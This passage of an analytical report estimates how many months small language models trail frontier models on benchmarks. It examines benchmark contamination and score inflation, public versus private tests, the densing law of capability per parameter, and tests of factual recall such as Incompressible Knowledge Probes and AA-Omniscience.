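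| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 2 | 9.9 | 9.6 to 10.3 |
| General tests (MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard) | 3 | 13.3 | 12.4 to 16.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5 | 17.7 | 8.0 to 20.3 |
| All | 15 | 11.1 | 4.4 to 20.3 |

The overall median barely depends on the doubtful dates. Adding 2.8 months to the five lags that might start with o1-preview raises the median to 11.2 months. VibeThinker-1.5B was not the first small model to reach its scores on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and without those two rows the median is 10.5 months. The choice of tests matters more. The median would be 17.7 months with only GPQA Diamond and 7.8 months with only AIME 2025.

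The lags show no trend over the years that stands out from the scatter. The yearly medians differ by about 5 months, while the lags within 2025 alone differ by 16 months. Only one match is from 2023, and all three from 2026 belong to one model. The matches before 2025 also come from general tests, while most of the later ones come from maths and science tests.

The AIME lags do seem to grow, from between 4 and 8 months in mid-2025 to about 11 months in November 2025 and June 2026. But reasoning models were only seven months old when Qwen3-1.7B came out, so long lags on the higher scores were impossible at first and the later ones had more room to grow. The choice of exam also makes a large difference. VibeThinker-3B took five maths competitions, and its lag varied by more than seven months:

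| Maths test | VibeThinker-3B's score | First frontier model at that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 11.2 |
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8 | o3, April 2025 | 14.0 |

Some of that variation comes from gaps in the data. Weibo's comparison omits o4-mini, which OpenAI released with o3. If o4-mini had already scored 91.4% on AIME 2025, that lag would be 14.0 months as well. On IMO-AnswerBench, GPT-5 scored 76.0%, so a small model scoring half a point less would have had a lag of 10.3 months.

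The lags show no clear trend, which suggests that small models sped up when frontier models did, at least on the tests where they caught up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 onward as it had before. If small models had kept to their old pace, later matches should have had clearly longer lags.

### Scores that small models have not matched

The clearest case is TriviaQA, the factual-recall test on which Phi-3-mini fell far short of GPT-3.5. No later small model is known to have matched GPT-3.5 on it, although developers now seldom report the test. If the original GPT-3.5 was as good at recall as the version Microsoft tested, this lag has already lasted four years, more than twice as long as any of the fifteen lags in the table.

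The record on GPQA Diamond is less clear. o1's score of 75% was two years old in December 2026, and no model within the size limit in Weibo's two comparisons had reached it. VibeThinker-3B came closest, with 72.9% using CLR. But the comparisons leave out the Nanbeige models, which do well on similar questions, so one of them may already have passed 75%.

MiniCPM5-2B's scores at or near zero on CritPt and GDP.pdf can't yet show a two-year lag, because frontier models from 2024 may never have been tested on either. Running GPT-4o and o1 on both tests would show whether small models trail them or whether they also score close to zero.

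## Checking that a match is real

A small model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. If its score is inflated, the lag will look shorter than it is, or the match may not exist.

### How a score gets inflated

The best-known cause of a false match is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train on web text, which includes benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that removing exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases remain.

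Sometimes there is obvious evidence that a model has seen the test questions before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have only learned to continue text. Each model was given some solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a typo. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four models to last. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. This correction is probably too harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway.

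Developers of small models often start from a base model that another company trained, as Weibo did for VibeThinker-1.5B. They can inherit leaked questions without knowing it.

A developer can also write synthetic training problems that closely resemble the test, without using the test itself. The model then does well on familiar kinds of question and worse on slightly different ones. The same researchers tested two large models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, although some of the changed tasks may have been harder.

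Training a model to use the test's answer format can raise its score too. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran the 7-billion-parameter deepseek-math-7b-rl on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. It scored 18.7% with one common prompt and 76.0% with another. The scoring program marks a correct answer as wrong if the answer isn't where the program expects it, so a model trained on the format has an advantage.

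Finally, developers can run a test several times and report only the best score. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model for Japanese law whose score on one bar exam paper varied by 10 to 16 points out of 175 over four runs. On the 2026 exam, successful candidates averaged only 8 points more than all candidates. Short maths exams have the same problem. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 30 questions, the standard deviation of its score is about 8 percentage points, and the best of four runs will average about 79%. Averaging many runs removes this luck, but *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that 50 attempts at each problem don't increase the number of problems tested.

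### A fresh copy of a school maths test

To measure how inflated GSM8K scores were, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write a new version called GSM1k. The writers saw examples from GSM8K and wrote original problems with the same number of steps, without using language models. After several rounds of checking, 1,205 problems remained.

The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. The new test was therefore no harder, so a model that did clearly worse on it probably had an inflated score on the old one.

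| Model family | Models tested | Change in score on the new test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | −8.0 to −3.5 |
| Phi | 6 | −6.3 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | −6.2 to −1.1 |
| Gemma | 4 | −4.3 to +0.1 |
| Mistral | 10 | −3.5 to +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.9 to +2.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.6 to +3.8 |

All six Phi models scored lower on the new test. Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, so its original score was inflated, but most of its ability was real. It still came close to Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters and scored 54.4%.

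One version of Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the old test, 78.8% to 76.0%. On the new test it scored 74.8% to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.0%, a difference of two or three questions. The small model lost its lead but still roughly matched GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Leaked questions explain only part of the inflation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it in training, tended to lose more points, but the correlation was only 0.36. One 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.2 points even though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suspect that it learned the test's solution steps from synthetic training data.

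The frontier models' scores barely fell. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The Llama 3 results also fit this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter versions lost 5.4 and 6.2 points, while the 70-billion-parameter versions lost 1.1 and 1.4. A leaked answer helps only with questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, and a small model would get more questions wrong.

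### Recent small models on new questions

The safest test is one written after the small model came out. None of the fifteen matches in the record comes from such a test. AIME 2025, for example, took place in February 2025, two months before the release of the first small model in the record to be tested on it. VibeThinker-3B's result comes closest, because it used programming contests from April and May 2026 and the model came out in June.

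Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected text that was new in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code, and measured how well 80 base models predicted it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so the score is a compression rate:

compression rate = 100 × bits needed to encode the text ÷ (8 × bytes in the original)

Lower is better. Qwen3.5-4B, from early 2026, averaged 6.98%. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, did slightly better at 6.79%, with almost twice as many parameters. The newer model won on Python (4.83% to 5.08%) and computer science papers (7.07% to 7.35%) but lost clearly on news (9.05% to 8.01%) and fiction (10.65% to 9.89%). Recent small models have therefore improved more on technical text than on text in general. The test can't give a lag, though, because it covers only open models and doesn't measure reasoning. (Tan and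 colleagues count 4.2 billion parameters for Qwen3.5-4B, which would put it within the size limit, unlike the estimate of 4.6 billion given earlier.)

*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes frontier models. It turns AIME problems into stories about things such as drones and energy systems. A harder version also hides some of the numbers, so the model has to work them out first.

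| Model | AIME 2024: original | As a story | With hidden numbers | AIME 2025: original | As a story | With hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| o1-mini | 60.0 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |

On the original AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 70.4%, easily beating o1-mini. The first model in the study to reach that score was DeepSeek-R1, which gives a lag of 3.3 months. The lag would be 4.8 months if o1, which the researchers didn't test, could also reach 70.4%. On the story version, o1-mini scored higher than Qwen3-4B, so the lag grows to 7.5 months. However, those two scores differ by less than one question, and on AIME 2025 rewriting the problems as stories doesn't change the lag.

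Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main reason Qwen3-4B scored lower on the story versions of the problems. Its score fell by 18 points on AIME 2024 and 25 on AIME 2025, whereas memorisation should have caused a larger drop on the 2024 exam, which had been public for longer. The stories probably made the problems harder as well as unfamiliar, and that lowered the small model's score more than GPT-5's.

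### Public and private tests

If developers tune models to public tests, those models should look worse on private tests, whose questions are not released. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight private ones, using about 110 cases in which an open-weight model matched a score that a closed model had reached earlier. As of May 2026, the lag was about 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

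Developers of open models may leave some test questions in their training data, train towards the tests, or both. The lag may be longer still in real use, because developers also train on the general kinds of task that private tests contain.

Contamination can't explain the whole difference, because private tests also differ from public ones in subject and difficulty. The public group includes school maths, multiple-choice exams and programming. The private group includes research-level maths, visual puzzles, trick questions and unusual machine-learning tasks. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, so it can't separate the effects of secrecy and subject. The newsletter Interconnects AI also reports that open models are far behind on a few unfamiliar kinds of test, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many others.

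A model can also score lower on new questions because they are harder, even if it hasn't memorised answers to the old ones. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on those from 2025, which it could not have seen in training. It answered the 2025 problems correctly whenever it finished its reasoning, but it finished less often than on the older ones, which suggests that the newer problems were harder for it.

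How the tests are run may also widen the difference. On six of the nine public benchmarks, many scores come from developers or outside submissions, and developers tend to choose favourable settings. On private tests, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, and companies receive the ARC-AGI questions when their models are tested. Any leak would favour closed models and make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

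The extra four months are therefore the combined effect of contamination, tuning, subject, difficulty and testing conditions. A fairer test would pair each public benchmark with a private version of equal difficulty, as GSM1k did.

### Would the difference be larger for small models?

The study covers open models of any size, and there are reasons to expect both a smaller and a larger difference for small ones.

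Small models memorise less. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that included up to 3,162 copies of a maths test. With the same number of copies, the larger models gained more. Scores stayed low with 10 copies or fewer and jumped at around 100, but the gains vanished when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. Multiple-choice scores can rise with fewer copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), four copies raised the accuracy of a 774-million-parameter model by 15 percentage points.

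Training on more new text also weakened the effect of the leaks. Small models usually train on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, so a few leaked copies in the pre-training data should affect them less.

This protection doesn't extend to the last stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason, because little new text follows. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six benchmarks to the last-stage data of a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained on a similar amount of clean data, and 40.0% instead of 21.7% on AIME 2025. Much of the recent progress of small models comes from this stage, which developers concentrate on maths and programming, the subjects of the most popular tests.

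Some evidence suggests that size makes little difference. *CogMath* (2025) reports that standard maths tests overestimated both strong and weak models, although its smallest model had 8 billion parameters. In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), open models did no worse on a new Indian engineering entrance exam than on papers from earlier years, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower.

The difference between public and private tests is probably at least as large for small models, mainly because of how developers train them in the final stage and because they have less spare ability. If private tests added the same four months, the median lag of the fifteen matches would rise from 11.1 months to about 15. If they lengthened the lag in the same proportion, it would rise to about 20. These figures only illustrate how much the difference could matter. Measuring it directly would require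 running small models and old frontier models on the same private tests, chosen so that the small models score well above zero.

### When the ranking holds but the distances change

Removing suspect tests can change a result a lot even if it hardly changes the ranking of the models. Zhu (2026) found this in *The Price of Intelligence* when estimating how fast the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a capability scale, using ten older benchmarks to link earlier and later models. Zhu could check nine of those ten, and on six of them, models from different years scored higher or lower than their overall capability predicted. Contamination could cause that, but so could other differences between the years.

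Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The two rankings of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. The estimated fall in price slowed considerably, by an amount that depended on how Zhu allowed for errors in the capability scores:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall in log price, all ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
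| Ignore them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shrink uncertain scores towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Draw many plausible scores for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the annual fall shrinks from 59% to 32%. The difference in the last row is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The reason is that the price calculation uses the distances between models:

price change at equal capability = change in average price − β × change in average capability

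β is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability. In the first treatment, dropping the six benchmarks cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48 because the spacing between the models changed, though their order stayed nearly the same.

A lag estimate has the same weakness if it converts points into months or relies on fitted lines. Suppose the frontier model scores 150 and the frontier gains 10 points a year. A small model that scores 140 is then 12 months behind. If removing suspect tests lowers the small model's score to 135, the estimated lag grows to 18 months, even if the ranking of the models stays the same.

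A lag counted between release dates depends only on the models' order, which can change even with a correlation of 0.998. Among 496 models, that correlation corresponds to a typical shift of about nine places, which could be enough to move a small model past an older frontier model. Zhu also found that the scale was least precise for the weakest models because fewer people test them. Their typical error was more than twice that of the strongest models.

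### A checklist for a claimed match

1. Compare the date when the questions became public with the small model's release date. Don't rely on the developer's stated knowledge cutoff, because, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) warns, developers can add newer material in the last stage of training.
2. Find out who ran each model, and whether both had the same questions, prompt and scoring program.
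3. Check whether the score is an average or the best of several runs, and how many tokens and attempts each answer took.
4. Recalculate the lag with one or two more questions right, and with one or two more wrong.
5. Look for a result on reworded or newly written questions of similar difficulty. A developer's own search for leaked questions is weaker evidence.
6. Look for a second test of the same ability, preferably a private one, on which the small model also matches the same frontier model.
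7. If the lag comes from a composite index, recalculate it without the suspect benchmarks and check the number of months as well as the ranking.

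## Measuring reasoning and stored knowledge separately

Even when a match passes these checks, the small model has caught up only on the ability that the test measures. Phi-3-mini nearly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU but fell far short on TriviaQA, so a single lag can't describe both reasoning and recall. Two studies help explain why. One finds that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every three to four months, while the other finds that the number needed to recall obscure facts has hardly changed since 2023.

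### The densing law

Capability density measures how much ability a model has for its size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define it as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size.

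To use this definition, the researchers needed a curve relating a reference model's size to its score. They trained reference models in six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the text used to train their own MiniCPM-3-4B. Models this small score close to chance on benchmarks, so their scores are a poor guide to how a larger model would do. The researchers therefore predicted score from size in two steps.

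The first step predicts a model's loss from its size:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it. The loss falls smoothly as models grow, even while they are too weak to answer correctly.

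The second step predicts the score from the loss:

score = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(loss − l))) + d

This is an S-shaped curve that runs from the score expected from guessing to the highest possible score. Because γ is negative, a lower loss gives a higher score. The researchers fitted the curve to stronger models of up to 4 billion parameters, then checked that it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters.

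To calculate a model's density, the researchers run both steps backwards. For MiniCPM-3-4B, they use the second curve to convert its benchmark score into a loss, and the first to convert that loss into the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. They report a density of about 3, which means a reference model would need about 12 billion parameters to match this 4-billion-parameter one. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model could match it with less than a tenth of its parameters.

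Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models on five tests: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of maths problems and two sets of programming problems. They then fitted a line to the models that set new density records:

ln(highest density) = A × days + B

*Densing Law of LLMs* estimates that the maximum capability density of open models, meaning capability per parameter, grows exponentially at a rate of about 0.0073 per day. That gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.0073, or 95 days. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months uses a rounded growth rate. A later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

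Different pairs of models can give quite different rates. MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B with 35% of its parameters, 127 days after Mistral-7B's release, which implies a doubling time of 84 days. The 18-fold reduction in parameters from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini on MMLU took 25 months, or about six months per doubling.

The law also doesn't separate better methods from more training. The reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so some of the rise in density comes from using more computing power to train models of the same size. The researchers credit much of the growth to larger and better training data. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better model on a phone, but the trend depends partly on training budgets that keep growing.

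Contamination could also inflate the trend, because a line fitted to record-setting models follows whichever models have the most inflated scores. The researchers excluded instruction-trained models for this reason, but they acknowledge that many base models had also seen similar data. They also have an interest in the result, because their group develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest.

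Developers often make a small model by removing parts of a larger one or by distillation. Of the compressed models the researchers checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect the others had too little training after compression.

### A test made of obscure facts

Four of the five tests behind the densing law mainly measure reasoning or programming. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked whether the law also holds for facts that a model can't work out. Li, of the company Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, and most of the hard ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer scientists' publications.

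Six models of increasing size determine each question's tier. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. A model's overall score is its average across the tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

| Tier | Example | Ministral 3B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 96% | 99% | 100% |
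| 2 | The composer of the Enigma Variations | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | The year Hunan Normal University was founded | 40% | 94% | 99% |
| 4 | The year the journal *Cancer* first appeared | 11% | 75% | 96% |
| 5 | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 11% | 48% | 95% |
| 6 | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded | 3% | 13% | 67% |
| 7 | The river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into | 5% | 8% | 20% |
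| Average | | 36.5% | 62.2% | 82.6% |

Ministral 3B had the highest score of any small model in the study. It did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on common facts but much worse from the third tier onwards. Phi-3-mini scored only 28.9%.

Across 93 open-weight models, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

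This curve can also be used to calculate each model's knowledge density. Phi-3-mini's score of 0.289 corresponds to about 2 billion parameters. It actually has 3.8 billion, so its density is about 0.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score corresponds to about 245 billion parameters, although Li's margin of error is a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did. This is another reason to define small models by their total parameters.

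To test the densing law, Li added release dates to the analysis, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the score at a fixed size should rise each month by:

0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.013

Among these 100 models, the effect of a tenfold increase in size is 0.149. Li gives the predicted rise as 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

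Individual models show the same pattern. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, scored 43.8%. Qwen3.5 9B came out about two years later, is slightly larger and reasons before it answers, but it scored only 44.1%.

Common benchmarks give very different results. Li used developers' published scores to estimate how fast open models of a given size improved on four of them.

| Test | Models | Gain at a fixed size, in points per month |
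|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 |

SimpleQA is useful evidence because Li didn't write it, although ten models is a very small sample. GPQA Diamond and MMLU also require knowledge, but a model can often reach the answer by combining common facts or ruling out wrong options.

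Reasoning at length hardly helps with recall. Li compared the same model with and without reasoning in 30 cases and found that reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the hardest ones. By contrast, reasoning training accounts for many of the cases where small models matched frontier models most quickly on competition maths.

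### Why facts take up space

A skill can take few parameters because one method solves many problems. A model that has learned long division can divide numbers that weren't in its training data, and better training can produce the same skill with fewer parameters. But a fact like the founding year of a small museum can't be worked out from other facts, so the model has to either store it or guess.

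Some facts take fewer bits to store because the model can narrow down the answer. Li estimates that a founding year has about 500 plausible values. Picking one of them takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, and no training method can reduce that figure much further.

Estimates of how much a model can store differ by almost a factor of two. Using made-up facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6. Quantisation sets a further limit, since a parameter stored in 4 bits can't hold more than 4 bits of information.

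These figures let us calculate how many facts a 3-billion-parameter model could hold at most. Its capacity is 6 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter and 10.8 billion at 3.6. The number of facts depends on how many bits each one needs. Nine bits are enough for a founding year but not for the institution's name, so the table also shows 100 bits per fact, which we assume covers a name and a few details.

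| Bits per fact | Facts at 2 bits per parameter | Facts at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 670 million | 1.2 billion |
| 100 | 60 million | 108 million |

These are upper limits because they assume that every parameter stores facts, with none left for grammar or reasoning, and that the model saw each fact often enough in training to learn it. Real models probably hold far fewer facts. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Lu and colleagues also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, so a 3-billion-parameter model could memorise about 0.3% of Wikidata.

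The storage limit alone doesn't explain why recall has stayed flat. It means recall can't keep doubling at a fixed model size, but today's small models may not have reached it. A model well below the limit could learn more facts from better training, and storing skills more compactly would free up parameters for facts. The evidence that recall has already stalled comes from the measured trend, so that conclusion depends on how reliable the measurement is.

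### How reliable is the flat trend?

Li's study needs more scrutiny than most because it has a single author and went online without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-ran an early version and found serious errors. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places share a name. The scoring code also didn't match the paper's description of it. After corrections, the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days. Li later revised the scoring and removed 89 questions.

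The trend stayed flat in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the reasoning versions, left out the open models that Li had used to set the tiers, and tried two scoring rules. The change at a fixed size stayed within 0.004 a month of zero, about a third of what the densing law would predict. They also point out that the law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, so Li's result limits the law's scope but doesn't refute it.

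The result is also weaker than the claim that knowledge can't be compressed at all. Rearranging Li's formula gives the doubling time of knowledge density:

doubling time in months = 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ monthly rise in score

Knowledge density would double about every 35 months at the measured rise of 0.0013, or every 14 months at the top of the interval, 0.0033. The data rule out doubling every 3.5 months, but not slow improvement.

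Newer models may also recall more than their scores show, because some decline to answer when they are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. If open models have also become more likely to decline, their scores could hide a real gain in recall. However, Sturb and LawrenceC found the same flat trend with a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, which favours models that decline when uncertain.

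The hardest questions are a poor measure of what small models know. SmolLM2-360M, with 362 million parameters, scored 18% on the seventh tier, close to GPT-5.5's 20%, though it almost certainly knows far fewer obscure facts. Half of that tier's questions are about computer scientists, and a model gets half marks for naming the right research field without any supporting detail, so much of SmolLM2-360M's score probably comes from guessing. Guessing adds noise, but it is unlikely to hide a trend ten times as steep as the measured one.

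Developers' choices about training text affect recall a good deal. Ministral 3B recalls as much as Li's curve predicts for a model twice its size, while Phi-3-mini recalls only as much as predicted for one half its size. Microsoft removed some facts from Phi-3-mini's training text, such as the results of individual football matches, to leave more room for reasoning, according to its report on the model. How often a fact appears in the training text also matters. Across 78 questions about places and institutions, the number of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. A developer could therefore teach a small model a chosen subject well by training it on more text about that subject.

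Such choices are unlikely to let a model with 4.5 billion parameters match GPT-3.5 Turbo across all subjects. Li's curve predicts the size of 86% of open models to within a factor of three, but this model would have to recall as much as a typical one with 245 billion parameters, 54 times its size. Even at the bottom of the margin of error for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the typical model would be 17 times its size.

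Li tested few recent small models, which is the main gap in the evidence. The study includes Qwen3.5 0.8B, from 2026, but not Qwen3-4B, MiniCPM5-2B or any Nanbeige models.

### Recent small models on professional knowledge

Artificial Analysis has tested some of these models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The Omniscience Index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from that percentage, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by answering wrongly.

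| Model | Parameters | Tested | Correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | September 2026 | 8% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | September 2026 | 16% | −53 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.17 billion | December 2026 | 19% | −3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | December 2026 | 17% | −6 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | December 2026 | 23% | −2 |

The rise from 8% to 19% is weak evidence that small models improved in three months. Artificial Analysis revises its tests often and doesn't state which version of AA-Omniscience it used for either result, so the questions may have changed between September and December. MiniCPM5-2B also declined to answer most of the questions and might have scored well above 8% if it had guessed more often.

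The December results are easier to compare with one another, and they fit poorly with Li's argument. Nanbeige4.3-3B beat a model with more than six times as many parameters, whereas Li's curve would predict that it would trail by about 13 points on Li's own questions. A difference in caution doesn't explain the result, because the published error rates imply that both models gave a definite right or wrong answer to about 41% of the questions.

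Nanbeige's developer may have trained the model more heavily on professional subjects, which would help more on this test than on Li's questions about museums and rivers. The model's long reasoning may also have helped it work out some answers. Or its training data may have included some of the test questions, since Jackson and colleagues published part of the set. Running both models on Li's questions would show whether Nanbeige4.3-3B recalls more in general or only on professional subjects.

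Frontier models are still far ahead. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39%, and Nanbeige4.3-3B had half that a year later.

### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. Li cites Mallen and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models were unreliable on little-known subjects, and that looking up the answer worked when the models couldn't recall it. A model given the right page only has to read the answer from it, which small models can learn to do.

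Training can greatly improve how well a small model searches. Nanbeige4.1-3B made a large gain on long searches with tools, though its capacity for facts can't have grown nearly as much. That result compares two versions of the model, so it doesn't show how much search adds to a single model. Testing a small model on the AA-Omniscience questions with and without search would measure this directly.

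The published scores show how much could depend on whether a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model searches only when it would otherwise decline to answer, and the search always succeeds. MiniCPM5-2B answered 8% of the questions correctly and declined 71%, so it could reach 79%. Qwen3.5 9B answered twice as many correctly, but its index of −53 implies that it got 69% wrong. It wouldn't search on those questions, so it could reach at most 31%, despite having more stored knowledge.

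A developer could avoid the problem by making the model search every time, but this would be slower, and the pages it reads would take up scarce memory on a phone. Search results can also mislead a model that can't tell a reliable page from an unreliable one.

Searching well takes some knowledge too. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms, which a model must interpret in context before it can write a useful query. A model also needs knowledge to recognise which facts are relevant. If a user asks about a medicine without mentioning a dangerous interaction, a model that has never learned about such interactions may not search for one.

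Web search also makes a model on a phone less independent, because searching requires a connection and the search company can see and block the queries. A downloaded reference library would avoid these problems but take up storage.

### What lag can be stated for knowledge?

For common facts, small models have largely caught up. Ministral 3B answered 96% of the first-tier questions, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 99%.

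For obscure facts, we can give only a minimum lag. On Li's questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2% and a version of GPT-4 scored 68.6%. If the original GPT-4 would have scored about the same as that version, frontier models had passed 62.2% by March 2023 at the latest. No small model in the study had come close to that score by June 2026, so the lag was at least 39 months, unless a small model that Li didn't test had already caught up. The smallest open-weight model of known size to pass 62.2% was Step 3.5 Flash, which has 197 billion parameters, about 44 times the limit for a small model.

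This lag is consistent with the TriviaQA result and is more than three times the median for the fifteen matches, most of which come from reasoning tests.

Ministral 3B is 26 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. If small models gained 1.29 points a month, as the densing law implies, they would close that gap in 20 months. At 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's interval, they would need six and a half years.

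AA-Omniscience gives a shorter minimum lag because the test is new. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 39%, while the best small-model result reported here was still 19% in December 2026. If the questions have stayed equally hard, the lag is at least 17 months.

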